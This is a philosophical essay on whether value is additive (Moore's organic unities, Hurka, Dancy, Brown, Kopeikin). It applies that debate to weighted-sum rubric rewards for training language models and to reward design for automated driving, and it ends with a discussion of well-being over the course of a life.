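Brown asks why we should prefer one set of parts to another that produces the same totals. Schwarz admits that he isn't sure how to respond, but he says we have more to go on than judgements about whole outcomes, because we also judge that some features of an outcome count in its favour and others against it. This seems right. It gives additivists a reason to prefer desert to Brown's atomic parts, but the reason is only as strong as our separate conviction that desert matters.

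*Atomism About Value* (Alm 2004) defends the explanatory version that Brown sets aside. Alm calls a feature fundamental in a context if no other fact about value determines what it contributes there, and argues that a fundamental feature contributes the same amount everywhere. In Kant's ranking, what happiness contributes depends on whether the person deserves it, so happiness isn't fundamental, and its varying contribution doesn't count against Alm's view. A conditional theorist such as Dancy will deny that there is always a deeper feature whose contribution stays fixed.

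### Parts that can exist alone

Brown can choose values for the parts freely only because the parts are incomplete. In his example, nobody can be happy without being either virtuous or vicious, so happiness never occurs alone as an outcome whose value would limit what we assign to it. But a gallery can cut a painting in two and hang one half as a whole work with its own value. A song's vocal line can also be complete, since a singer can perform it unaccompanied.

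For things like these, Brown thinks that additivity is significant but also quite implausible. He imagines a painting that is good because its two halves contrast. Suppose each half would be worth 3 on its own and the whole is worth 10. An additivist can't raise each half's value to 5 to make the sum work, because we can look at each half alone and see that it shows no contrast. The values of such parts also matter in practice, since a painter who thinks a picture is bad but one corner of it is good has a reason to crop it.

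## Whether the two views differ when they agree on every total

A painter deciding whether to crop a picture down to one good corner needs to know what that corner would be worth by itself. Moore and a conditional theorist can agree about this and about the value of the whole picture. They disagree only about what the corner is worth while it is part of the picture, and it isn't obvious that anything depends on the answer.

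In *Two Kinds of Organic Unity*, Hurka (1998) showed that the two views can always give the same overall value for a situation. He thought that neither view is better in this respect, but that each expresses some beliefs about value better than the other does.

### Two routes to the same total

Suppose again that wickedness is worth −10, the pain of punishment is worth −4 in itself, and their combination adds +6. On Moore's account of punishment, the total is −8. A conditional theorist can reach the same total by adding the 6 to the value of one of the parts.

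| | Wickedness | Pain | Combination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore | −10 | −4 | +6 | −8 |
| Conditional view, if the pain changes | −10 | +2 | 0 | −8 |
| Conditional view, if the wickedness changes | −4 | −4 | 0 | −8 |

Translating in the other direction is just as easy. If a conditional theorist says that pain is worth −4 when undeserved and +2 when deserved, Moore can keep it at −4 and assign the difference of 6 to the combination. If both parts change, he can add up the changes:

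$$V_{\text{as a whole}} = [V_{\text{here}}(x) - V_{\text{alone}}(x)] + [V_{\text{here}}(y) - V_{\text{alone}}(y)]$$

Here $V_{\text{here}}$ is the value the conditional theorist thinks a part has inside the whole, and $V_{\text{alone}}$ is the value both sides think it has by itself. The recipe works for any total, so no judgement about a total can favour either view. This remains true under Dancy's rule that a whole is never worth more than the sum of the values its parts have inside it, because he can raise those values until they cover the total. Similarly, the author of a rubric can either lower the score for confidence in a wrong answer or subtract a separate penalty.

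Each conditional description translates into only one description in Moore's terms, but many translate into the same one, because the 6 units could be assigned to the pain, to the wickedness or partly to each. Conditional theorists therefore have to say which parts change in value, and their critics complain that the choice is often arbitrary.

### Where the value seems to belong

Hurka later compared the views by asking which better fits our responses to particular cases. The case of deserved pain favours Moore. If punishment raises the total above −10 and the whole improvement is assigned to the pain, the pain must be worth more than zero, which makes it good. Hurka objects that we would then have no reason to regret the pain. Assigning the 6 units to the wickedness instead avoids this, since the pain stays at −4. But then an act of cruelty committed last year becomes less bad when the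 culprit goes to prison, which is hard to believe.

Posthumous achievement favours the conditional view. Derek Parfit imagined someone who works to preserve Venice. He suggested that this person's life is better if, after their death, the city survives because of their work than if it perishes. Suppose the work is worth 5 without the success and the success adds 7. Moore has to assign the 7 to a whole made up of the work, the later existence of Venice and the causal relation between them. Hurka thinks this doesn't fit our response, which is that the life and the work themselves are better. A Moorean could answer that a life includes its effects, so the larger whole *is* the life, but then the Venice of 2100 would be part of the life of someone who died in 2000.

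Hurka's other example concerns limits on value. Some people may think whooping cranes are valuable, but that no number of them could make up for the total absence of humanity and its achievements. The value of a flock must then stay below some limit, however large the flock grows. Suppose one crane is worth 10, ten cranes are worth 65 and a hundred are worth just under 100, which is the limit. On the conditional view, each crane is worth 10 when it is the only one, 6.5 when there are ten and about 1 when there are a hundred. On Moore's view, each crane is always worth 10, so the combination itself must have a value of −35 in a flock of ten and about −900 in a flock of a hundred. Hurka calls this kind of account "hopelessly artificial".

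The subtraction is odd, but so is the idea that a crane loses most of its value when other cranes hatch. A Moorean could say that each bird is as valuable as ever and that one more bird makes less difference to a large flock. That reply describes the extra bird's contributory value, which both sides accept, but it doesn't explain why the combination should be so bad, and Hurka is right that Moore's formula requires it to be.

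Beauty would also support the conditional view if Hurka were right that admiring something with no intrinsic goodness is a kind of mistake, because on the conditional view a painting can become good when someone looks at it. But Lemos's example of the well-cut suit makes beauty weaker evidence than the Venice example.

Hurka concluded that Moore was mistaken to restrict intrinsic value to what depends on a thing's own nature. The restriction makes no difference to totals, and it sometimes excludes the most natural description of a case. Moore's rule applies to every part of every whole, so the Venice case alone would refute it. The case of deserved pain counts only against the view that context *always* works by changing the values of parts. Hurka can therefore accept Moore's description of punishment and still reject his rule.

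### Compassion and malice

Hurka's treatment of compassion and malice starts from a small set of rules, which Hiller (2012), in *The Unusual Logic of Hurka’s Recursive Account*, states in a simplified form. Two basic rules make pleasure good and pain evil. Four further rules apply to pleasures and pains that are about something good or evil:

| | About something good | About something evil |
|---|---|---|
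| Pleasure | Good | Evil |
| Pain | Evil | Good |

Both sets of rules apply to the same feelings. If Jane is pained by Mary's pain, her feeling is evil because it is a pain and good because it is a pain about something evil. John's gloating is good because it is a pleasure and evil because of its object. This is closer to Moore's view than to the conditional view, since the feeling keeps its value as a pleasure or a pain and gains a further value from its relation to its object.

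Hurka argues that compassionate pain is still bad, because people sometimes hide their troubles from friends to spare them the pain of sympathising. If that pain were simply good, we would have reason to tell our friends about every ache. His paper on hybrid theories gives an example with the same structure within one life, in which someone is ashamed of a malicious desire. The shame is unpleasant, but it fits its object, and there may be a further good in having the shame together with the desire. Hurka adds that this good may be hard to see because the evil of the desire outweighs it. For instance, if the desire is worth −10, the unpleasantness −2 and the combination +5, the total is −7, which is still bad but better than the −10 of the desire without the shame.

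Hiller finds it odd that one state should be both good and evil, because we usually treat these as opposite ends of a scale. One alternative is that all pain is evil, whatever it is about. Compassion might then seem good only because it tends to accompany other good things, such as wishing someone well or helping them. Without giving Jane's pain two values, this view explains why we hide our troubles. But it implies that, if Jane's kindness and helpfulness stayed the same, it would be better if she felt no pain about Mary. Some people will accept that, while others will think her response would be missing something.

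Hurka also argues directly against the conditional view of malice. A conditional theorist would presumably change the first basic rule to "pleasure is good unless it is about something evil". Suppose A is enjoying something, B feels envious pain at A's pleasure, and C takes sadistic pleasure in B's pain. Whether C's pleasure is good depends on whether B's envy is evil. B's envy is evil if it is pain about something good, which depends on whether A's pleasure is good. So the rule about pleasure relies on the rule about envy, which relies on the rule about pleasure. Hurka thought this circularity was vicious.

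Hiller replies by restricting the basic rules to pleasures and pains that aren't about other pleasures and pains, or about anything else on a list of basic goods and evils. If A is enjoying the taste of chocolate, a basic rule makes this pleasure good. B's envy is then evil because it is pain about something good, and C's pleasure is evil because it is pleasure about something evil. Each verdict depends only on the one before it. The reasoning would be circular only if A's pleasure were about B's pain or C's pleasure, which Hiller considers practically impossible.

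This reply succeeds. A rule can refer to its own earlier results without being circular. For example, we can define each whole number as one more than the previous one, provided we specify the first. The conditional view of malice is therefore consistent, and Hurka's argument gives no reason to think that John's pleasure is still good while he gloats.

### Whether a part can add value it doesn't have

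Dancy thinks the two views differ in more than which description sounds natural. In *Are there organic unities?*, he argues for the conditional view on the grounds that values and reasons are essentially linked. There is a reason to keep an ugly patch that improves a painting, and he holds that a part can't add value it doesn't have, so he concludes that the patch has value in the painting.

Moore can answer that the reason to keep the patch comes from the value of the painting. If the painting is worth 10 with the patch and 7 without it, the difference of 3 is the reason to keep it. Reasons are still tied to value, but the value belongs to the whole painting rather than to the patch. Similarly, reasons to look after a brush come from the value of the paintings it can produce. Dancy could reply that the patch, unlike the brush, is part of what we admire. That is true, but we could admire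 the painting for its own sake and still want the patch only because it makes the painting better.

Brown argued in *Two kinds of holism about values* that the link favours Moore instead, because fixed values preserve a necessary connection between values and reasons that Dancy accepts. Dancy's distinction between the value a part has and the value it contributes suggests one way to support this. Take the joke that is worth 5 at a certain point in a speech but makes the speech only 3 better. If another line would make the speech 4 better, a speaker who wants the best speech should use that line instead. The reason to keep the joke therefore has a strength of 3, although the joke supposedly has a value of 5. If values and reasons have to match, the extra 2 units are as much a problem for Dancy as the valueless patch is for Moore.

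Dancy might say that the 5 units give the audience a reason to enjoy the joke, even if they don't give the speaker an equally strong reason to keep it. So the dispute depends on which reasons the link is about. If it is about reasons to act, the link favours neither side, because the strength of those reasons follows the difference the part makes, and both sides can agree on that difference. If it is about reasons to admire or care about the part for its own sake, Dancy needs to show that the patch deserves such an attitude, and its usefulness to the painting doesn't show this.

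A restorer would make the same decision on either view, as long as they don't count the same benefit twice. Suppose another repair would make the painting 5 better but would cover the patch. Keeping the patch is worth only 3, so the restorer should choose the repair. Someone who added the patch's value of 3 to the painting's gain of 3 would get 6 and wrongly keep the patch. Conditional theorists can avoid this mistake by treating the two 3s as descriptions of the same benefit.

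### Whether the value of a part in its place is redundant

Brown also argues that conditional theorists multiply values needlessly. As Fletcher explains, Brown writes $V_y(x)$ for the value of $x$ considered as a part of $y$. Everything counts as a part of itself, so the value of $x$ considered as a whole is $V_x(x)$. Brown thinks that we need only $V_x(x)$, and not a $V_y(x)$ that changes with $y$. For example, once we know that John's gloating is worth −10, we can decide whether to prevent it without knowing what his pleasure is worth as a part of it.

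Fletcher replied that Moore needs a new object of evaluation wherever the conditional theorist needs a new value. We can check this by counting the values in Fletcher's example of A, who takes pleasure in believing that B admires him. Moore needs one value for the pleasure, three for B's possible attitudes and three for the combinations, which makes seven. The conditional theorist needs three for B's attitudes and three for the pleasure in its different settings, which also makes seven if we include the pleasure's value by itself. The two lists contain the same information, because the extra value Moore assigns to each combination is the difference between the pleasure's value in that setting and its value by itself.

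Brown's argument about redundancy also creates a problem for Moore. Someone who has to choose among the three situations needs only their totals, which are +20, +3 and −10, so Moore's fixed value of +5 for the pleasure is as redundant as the changing values. The fixed value would be useful if the pleasure could occur by itself, as the corner of a painting can, but whenever A is pleased in this way, B either has some attitude to him or has none.

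Where a part can exist by itself, its value in isolation is useful, but both sides can agree on that value. The corner is worth the same to the painter after cropping, whichever view is true. The two sides still disagree about its value before cropping, but this makes no difference to whether the painter should crop the picture. That value may not be redundant, however, because it might affect how we should feel about the part. Brown's argument succeeds only if the value has no such use, so counting values can't settle whether it succeeds.

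### Indignation at a vicious person's pleasure

Conditional theorists and Zimmerman both object to welcoming John's pleasure while he gloats. But there is also an argument that our feelings about vicious people support fixed values.

Conditional theorists claim that when a cruel man is having a wonderful time, his pleasure isn't good. Yet indignation seems fitting, and the argument is that this is best explained by his pleasure being good. If his character had stripped the pleasure of its value, he wouldn't be getting anything good, and it would be less clear what there was to be indignant about. The case would then support Moore's rule, although it was offered as a counterexample.

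Kopeikin (2021), in *Value Invariabilism and Two Distinctions in Value*, replies that the argument conflates two kinds of final value. Something can be good simpliciter, meaning good but not *for* anyone in particular, or good for a certain person. The cruel man's pleasure may be good for him without being good simpliciter. Kopeikin argues that its being good for him better explains our indignation, and this is compatible with pleasure having no fixed value simpliciter.

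A test case would be something good that doesn't benefit the vicious person. Suppose the cruel man inherits a beautiful garden, which the public enjoys, and dies without ever hearing of it. The garden is good and it is his, but indignation at his good fortune seems out of place because the garden did nothing for him. If he had spent his last summer happily sitting in it, indignation would make sense. This supports Kopeikin's explanation, since our indignation seems to depend on whether he benefits.

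Moore couldn't have accepted this explanation. According to Hurka, Moore held that a phrase such as "my own good" can only mean that something belonging exclusively to me is good absolutely. If so, a pleasure that is good for the cruel man is also good absolutely, and the two explanations of our indignation are the same. Hurka doesn't think that well-being, or what is good for a person, has independent moral significance either. But most people seem to understand the thought that a swindler's holiday is good for the swindler without being a good thing. Unless Mooreans can show that this thought is confused, the argument from indignation fails.

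Kopeikin's distinction also weakens the evidence that our sorrow at deserved pain provides for Moore's view. A conditional theorist can say that the pain makes the world better but is bad for the person who suffers it, and that we feel regret on that person's behalf. Similarly, we hide our troubles from our friends because sympathetic pain is bad for them, whether or not it is bad simpliciter.

To decide between these explanations, we would need a whole with a bad part that isn't bad for anyone. If Moore is right, we should regret that part even while we approve of the whole. The ugly patch is a possible example, because it improves the painting and harms nobody. Someone who understands the painting doesn't usually feel sorry that the patch is there, which suggests that our sorrow about punishment is for the person, not for the pain itself. A Moorean could reply that an ugly patch was never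 bad enough to regret. A more serious evil that harmed nobody would be a better test, but it is hard to think of one.

The distinction between what is good for someone and what makes the world better can affect what people should do. Suppose that telling a friend about your illness would make the world slightly better overall but would be bad for the friend. If you have a special reason to protect your friends, you may still have good grounds to keep quiet. That reason depends on what is good or bad for the friend, and it is compatible with both Moore's view and the conditional view of what makes the world better.

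## What a summed reward assumes about its components

Training on rubrics usually uses a weighted sum of the criterion scores as the reward, $R = w_1 s_1 + \dots + w_n s_n$. Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* that existing methods generally combine the criteria linearly with fixed weights.

### Independent scoring and fixed weights

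Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rewards of this kind to train a model on medical and scientific questions. For each question, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria and labelled each one essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7) or optional (0.3). Another language model checked the response against each criterion. The reward was the total weight of the criteria the response met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

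A summed reward assumes independent scoring, meaning that a judge can decide each score without knowing the others. Gunjal and colleagues explicitly require that a judge be able to assess each item "in isolation". A summed reward also assumes fixed weights, meaning that a point on one criterion is worth the same whatever else the response contains.

Either assumption can fail without the other. A judge can score "sounds reassuring" independently, without knowing whether the answer is correct, but the criterion shouldn't have a fixed weight, because reassurance is harmful if the patient is in danger. "Is as cautious as the evidence requires" may deserve the same credit in every answer, but a judge can't score it without checking how good the evidence is.

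An author who makes both assumptions values each part once and adds, as an atomist does. Gunjal and colleagues also include pitfalls, phrased positively, such as "The response avoids misinformation", with a weight of 0.9. An answer that asserts nothing also avoids misinformation, so it would earn the same credit on this criterion as a careful and informative one. Sums can also encourage padding, because an extra sentence might satisfy another criterion and often loses no points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that trained models' answers became less appropriate, and it traces much of that decline to this incentive.

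### Correct and confident advice

Suppose again that a patient asks about the dose of a medicine. Criterion *a* is that the advice is correct, and criterion *b* is that it is confident. The invented numbers below give the true quality of each kind of answer.

| | Confident | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong | −4 | 0 |

Confidence makes the patient more likely to follow the advice. It therefore improves correct advice by 4 and makes wrong advice worse by 4.

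To test whether a sum can produce these values, we compare the effect of confidence in correct advice with its effect in wrong advice. Writing *v* for quality, the difference between the two effects is

$$v(a,b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\text{neither}) = 10 - 6 - (-4) + 0 = 8$$

Game theorists use this quantity to measure how two players interact in a coalition (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010, *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*). If quality were a sum, it would be 0, because confidence would add the same amount to any advice. Here it is 8, so no choice of weights fits. Changing the scale wouldn't help either, because confidence raises quality in one row and lowers it in the other, which violates separability.

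The author could still use the sum that comes closest. Marichal and Mathonet define this as the sum with the smallest squared errors, counting each case according to how often it occurs. If a proportion *p* of answers are correct, and correctness is independent of confidence, then the best weight for confidence is

$$w_b = 4p - 4(1-p) = 8p - 4$$

This is just the average effect of confidence, which is +4 in the correct answers and −4 in the wrong ones.

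If all four cases are equally common, *p* is 0.5 and confidence gets a weight of 0. The best-fitting sum then gives every correct answer 8 and every wrong answer −2, so it is off by 2 in each case. A model trained on it would get no extra reward for being confident when it is right or hesitant when it is wrong.

If nine answers in ten are correct, the weight rises to 3.2. The table shows the resulting scores if half of the answers are confident.

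| Answer | True quality | Best-fitting sum |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 10 | 9.6 |
| Correct and hesitant | 6 | 6.4 |
| Wrong and hesitant | 0 | −3.6 |
| Wrong and confident | −4 | −0.4 |

The sum is now very close for correct answers, but it ranks incorrect answers in the wrong order. On a question that the model always gets wrong, training would push the model towards confidence. Someone who checked only the overall fit would miss this, because the average squared error has fallen from 4 to 1.44. If the model were more accurate, with 99 answers in 100 correct, the best weight for confidence would rise to 3.92, and the sum would reward confident errors even more.

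### Two repairs with the same total

Let *a* and *b* equal 1 when the answer meets the criterion and 0 when it doesn't. A follower of Moore would keep the value of confidence at −4 and add an interaction term of 8 for answers that are both correct and confident:

$$R = 6a - 4b + 8ab$$

A conditional theorist would instead let the value of confidence depend on correctness:

$$R = 6a + (8a - 4)b$$

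Confidence is then worth +4 in correct advice and −4 in wrong advice. Both formulas give the four true values exactly. This is an instance of Hurka's result that the two views can always give the same totals.

The choice between them makes no difference to training software that uses only *R*. In a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes a group of responses to the same request. The software then calculates how far each response's reward is above or below the group's average:

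$$A = \frac{R - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Training then favours responses with a positive *A*. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the software adds up the scores before this step, a response's scores affect *A* only through their total. Subtracting 4 and adding 8 therefore trains the model exactly as adding 4 does.

Many recent rewards use a gate, a simpler conditional rule. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave a model credit for keeping within a length limit only if its answer was correct. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the whole sum by 0 if the response fails any of certain pass-or-fail criteria, so one failure cancels all other credit. *V-Rubrics* (2026) cancels the credit for a correct answer and for the positive criteria when a judge confirms a serious fault.

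A gate wouldn't fully fix the reward in the medical example. If confidence earned 4 points in correct advice and nothing in wrong advice, a confident error would score 0, the same as a hesitant one. Training would no longer favour confident errors, but it wouldn't discourage them either. In Dancy's terms, the gate only disables the value of confidence, but in this example error reverses that value, so confidence makes wrong advice worse.

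*Eat Your Precision* (2026) comes closer to the full conditional view. It instructs the judge to weight each criterion about something the answer should avoid. If the response violates the criterion, the judge must consider how much the violation damages that particular answer, so the same fault can receive a larger penalty in one response than in another.

### When the split into components matters

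The two repairs can have different effects if the software processes the component scores before adding them. Liu and colleagues argue that it should, because adding first discards information. Suppose a response can earn 0 or 1 on each of two criteria, and the model writes two responses. If their totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives them −0.71 and 0.71. If their totals are 0 and 2, it gives them the same numbers, although the better response now meets both criteria. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) similarly points out that rewards based on rubric points can't distinguish two responses that reach the same total by meeting different criteria.

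GDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, normalises each score separately and then adds the results:

$$A = w_1\,\frac{s_1 - \text{mean}(s_1)}{\text{standard deviation}(s_1)} + \dots + w_n\,\frac{s_n - \text{mean}(s_n)}{\text{standard deviation}(s_n)}$$

A final rescaling doesn't change the order of the responses. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) adopts the method partly so that no component dominates the others just because its scores are on a larger scale.

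With this method, the Moorean and conditional repairs can push a model in opposite directions. Suppose the model writes 16 answers to one question. Eight are correct and confident, seven are wrong and confident, and one is correct but hesitant. By the true values, each correct and confident answer is worth 4 more than the hesitant one.

On the Moorean repair, the three components are correctness, confidence and having both. Since 15 of the 16 answers are confident, the standard deviation of confidence is only 0.25, and dividing by it turns the confidence penalty of 4 into 16. The standard deviation of having both is about 0.52, so its bonus of 8 becomes about 15.5. The correct and confident answers therefore score 0.5 below the hesitant one.

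Under the conditional repair, the confidence component has a weight of 4 and is +1 for the correct and confident answers, −1 for the wrong and confident ones, and 0 for the hesitant one. Its standard deviation is about 1, so the correct and confident answers end up about 4 *above* the hesitant one. The two repairs give the same order in many other groups, including those with one answer of each kind. But an engineer who switches to separate normalisation can't assume that two formulas with the same total are still interchangeable.

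The two repairs also stop being interchangeable when someone changes a weight. Suppose the author doubles the score for confidence to emphasise it. On the conditional repair, a correct and confident answer rises from 10 to 14, and a wrong and confident one falls from −4 to −8. On the Moorean repair, doubling the −4 lowers the correct and confident answer from 10 to 6. A correct but hesitant answer also scores 6, so correct answers no longer gain anything from confidence.

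Reports of the component scores can mislead in a similar way. If a model gives 100 confident answers and 90 are correct, its average confidence score is −4 on the Moorean repair and +3.2 on the conditional one. A reader who saw only the Moorean confidence score, without the bonus, would conclude that the model's confidence was harmful. Reporting components separately is still useful. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an overall preference for one response over another doesn't reveal which criteria either of them met.

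Reusing a score in another task is even riskier. If nobody can check correctness there, training on the Moorean confidence score would simply make the model hesitant. The conditional score would be impossible to calculate, so the engineer would at least notice the problem. The conditional repair therefore seems safer when people will use the components separately, because its confidence score already depends on correctness.

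### Replacing the criterion or scoring the whole

An additivist would say that confidence was the wrong component to score. Schwarz recommends looking for a missing component whenever a sum fails, and here it is easy to find. Let *c* be the criterion that the answer's confidence matches its correctness, so that *c* equals 1 if the answer is correct and confident or wrong and hesitant, and 0 otherwise. Then

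$$R = 10a + 4c - 4$$

gives all four true values. Replacing confidence with matching confidence works for the same reason as replacing happiness with desert in Kant's ranking. It also depends on the numbers in the same way. If a confident error were worth −9, a mismatch would cost 9 in wrong answers and only 4 in correct ones, so this sum would fail too.

The new criterion makes fixed weights possible, but it can't be scored independently, because a judge has to know whether the answer is correct to tell whether the stated confidence fits it. The benefit usually outweighs this drawback if the judge has to check correctness anyway.

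Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model with a reward of this kind. The model gives an answer and also states its confidence *q*, a number from 0 to 1. With *y* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the gap between a forecast and what happened. With full confidence, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets −1. An answer with zero confidence gets 0, whether correct or not.

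One might worry that the model would deliberately give wrong answers with zero confidence, since these match perfectly. Damani and colleagues prove that it has no incentive to do so. If an answer has a chance *p* of being correct, its expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

The expected reward is highest when *q*, the model's stated chance of being right, equals *p*, its true chance. The expected reward is then *p*², which increases with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

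The logarithmic score lacks this property. It also encourages a forecaster to state the true probability, but its penalties have no limit. If it were added to the correctness reward, an answer with an even chance of being correct would have an expected reward of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, so the model would do better by giving it. Correctness and honest confidence are both worth rewarding, but adding the two rewards can create a bad incentive if their scales don't fit together.

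Damani and colleagues tested the Brier version on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. The average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right was 0.37 after training on correctness alone and 0.03 after training on the combined reward. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%.

Zimmerman's position suggests a different solution. "The answer is confident" may not be specific enough to deserve a score, so the reward designer would score more specific descriptions instead, such as "correct and confident". His view makes a practical difference only because of this replacement, since leaving a criterion out of a sum has the same effect as always scoring it 0.

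Two yes-or-no criteria have only four possible combinations of answers to score, but 20 have more than a million. Gunjal and colleagues tested a method that avoids listing the combinations, in which the judge reads the whole response together with the rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. This method did best overall in their tests, though they note that explicit weights are easier to interpret.

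| Position | Score for confidence | Reward in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | −4 in any advice, plus a bonus of 8 for the combination if the advice is correct | $6a - 4b + 8ab$ |
| Conditional view | +4 in correct advice, −4 in wrong advice | $6a + (8a - 4)b$ |
| Additive view | None, but 4 for confidence that matches correctness | $10a + 4c - 4$ |
| Zimmerman | None | One score for the whole answer: 10, 6, 0 or −4 |

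### Reward functions for automated driving

Engineers summed scores before anyone trained language models on rubrics. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to automated driving, ten of them in detail. Rewards in this field are commonly weighted sums of attributes such as collisions and progress towards the destination.

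In 13 of the 19 publications, the reward included points for behaviour that usually helps a car drive well, rather than for the outcomes people want. One reward, for example, penalised changing lanes. Changing lanes is often unnecessary, but the penalty also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably, so a fixed weight is wrong when changing lanes matters most.

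Knox and colleagues then compared two outcomes that almost anyone would rank the same way. In one, a car drives normally and crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. They could calculate the total reward for both outcomes under nine of the reward functions, and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total.

They also calculated how far a car would have to travel between collisions, on average, for driving to score higher than staying parked under each reward function. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving would score higher for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Real-world safety standards apply to all but one of the nine, which came from work on a racing game.

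These results are evidence of badly chosen weights more than of a problem with addition. Suppose completing half a journey adds 50 points and a collision subtracts 20. A car that crashes halfway then scores 30, more than the 0 for a parked car, but raising the collision penalty to 100 reverses the order. The way engineers chose the weights helps explain the mistake. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues started with a linear reward and adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Such weights may suit only the situations the engineers tested, just as a weight of 3.2 for confidence suits only a model that is right nine times in ten.

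Knox and colleagues also warn that the linear form could be wrong. If a successful journey means reaching the destination without a collision, neither progress nor safety has value without the other. In that case, no sum of separate scores for progress and safety can equal the value of every outcome, although a large enough penalty for collisions may still produce good driving.

### Incentives and values

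No published work seems to apply the dispute about organic unities to reward functions, so the match between the four positions and these reward designs is an inference from the arithmetic they share. The nearest precedent, *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019), applies results from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different people in them. These results appear to show that no formula for the value of a population can respect all of our strong intuitions. Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives shouldn't maximise a strict mathematical objective. That conclusion concerns conflicts between objectives and doesn't address whether a part keeps its value inside a whole.

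The comparison also has limits. Confidence in medical advice matters because of its effects on the patient, so even the "true" numbers in the example measure usefulness more than intrinsic value. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) warns that words such as "utility" and "value" make it easy to mistake a mathematical quantity for a moral one. A reward is also only a proxy for what its designer wants, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes how a system can earn a high reward without achieving the intended goal. A rubric author can therefore choose any of the four designs without taking a side in the philosophical dispute.

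A sum can train a model well even if the quality of the model's answers isn't additive. In the medical example, the sum with a weight of 3.2 for confidence still gives its highest score to correct and confident advice. A model that could learn to answer every question correctly would therefore give the best answers despite the faulty reward. The fault matters only for questions the model keeps getting wrong. Lan and colleagues trained models on one class of criteria at a time instead of the weighted sum, which improved results modestly. Their largest model scored 0.788 out of 1 on a test of medical conversations, compared with 0.762 for the same model trained on the sum.

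Conversely, a gate can be useful even if the thing it controls has a fixed value. Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems correctly and within a length limit. Brevity was much easier to learn than correctness, and reducing its weight by a quarter or a half made little difference to how often the model exceeded the limit. Rewarding brevity only in correct answers worked better. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the model was right 55.4% of the time before training. After training with GDPO, this fell to 53.1% when brevity was always rewarded, but rose to 57.7% with this gate. However, 12.3% of answers exceeded the limit with the gate, compared with 0.2% without it.

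The gate helped because it stopped the model from earning an easy reward while neglecting a harder one. Its success doesn't mean that brevity is worthless in a wrong answer. A short wrong answer wastes less of the reader's time than a long one, so brevity might be worth as much in a wrong answer as in a right one. An engineer can therefore make one score depend on another for reasons unrelated to whether the value of a part depends on the whole.

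## Adding up moments, lives and rewards over time

A rubric adds up features of a single response, but other sums run over time. Someone might judge a life by adding up how well it goes from day to day, and reinforcement learning usually adds up the rewards a system earns at successive steps. If the value of a part can depend on its surroundings, then the value of a moment can depend on what comes before and after it.

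### Lives that improve and lives that decline

Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and early setbacks, and leads to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, and ends in disaster and misery. Suppose each moment in one life matches an equally good or bad moment in the other, so both have the same sum of momentary well-being. Velleman expects most people to think the improving life is better. His argument requires only that this opinion be reasonable, since additivity would rule it out from the start.

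An additivist may suspect that we aren't imagining lives with equal sums of well-being, perhaps because we assume that misery is worse in old age than in childhood. Velleman doubts this, because he thinks people asked to explain their preference would be more likely to say that a life that improves is better than one that declines. He also argues that, if well-being summed, a happy childhood would be like money in the bank, yet nobody reads the early chapters of a biography and thinks the subject is "already fifteen years to the good". This second argument is weaker, because an additivist can say that fifteen good years raise the total but leave most of it undecided.

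Michael Slote suggested that goods count for more when they come late in life. Velleman thinks the timing itself matters little. A politician choosing between ten years of success in his thirties and ten in his fifties, knowing nothing else about his life, would probably be indifferent. He would care if he learned that the later success would be the culmination of a long struggle and the earlier one would precede a collapse. In another of Velleman's examples, ten troubled years of marriage are followed either by divorce and a happy second marriage or by happiness with the same person. Each day might be equally good in both lives, but in the second the bad years were not wasted.

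Velleman thinks later happiness changes what the troubled years contribute to the life, but not how bad they were at the time. In *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being*, Raibley therefore compares this view to Moore's, but finds it somewhat mysterious that well-being at a moment and well-being over a life should be so disconnected.

According to Raibley, atomists such as Fred Feldman and Ben Bradley have two replies. We may have overlooked some good or bad thing that the sum should include, or we may be confusing a good story with a good life. Bradley makes the second reply about James Dean, the film star who died young. Some people think that further years of pleasant but mediocre work would have made Dean's life worse, and Bradley answers that an early death only made it a better story. Velleman says he means the story of a better life, not a better story, but our reactions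 to his examples may still confuse the two.

In *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, Dorsey (2015) asks why a life's shape would matter. On his view, as Raibley describes it, achieving something over many years is a further good that belongs to no single moment. Once we count such achievements along with the moments, we can again add up the values. Dorsey supports this with cases in which order doesn't seem to matter. We have little reason to want the best hours of a weekend to come last. And if a machine produced all of someone's pleasures, it isn't clear that an improving series would be better than a declining one.

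These cases count against Slote and anyone who thinks a decline is bad in itself, but not against Velleman, who also thinks the connections between events matter more than their order. Velleman and Dorsey differ mainly over whether the extra value belongs to the life as a whole or to an achievement within it.

### Whether twice as many years are worth twice as much

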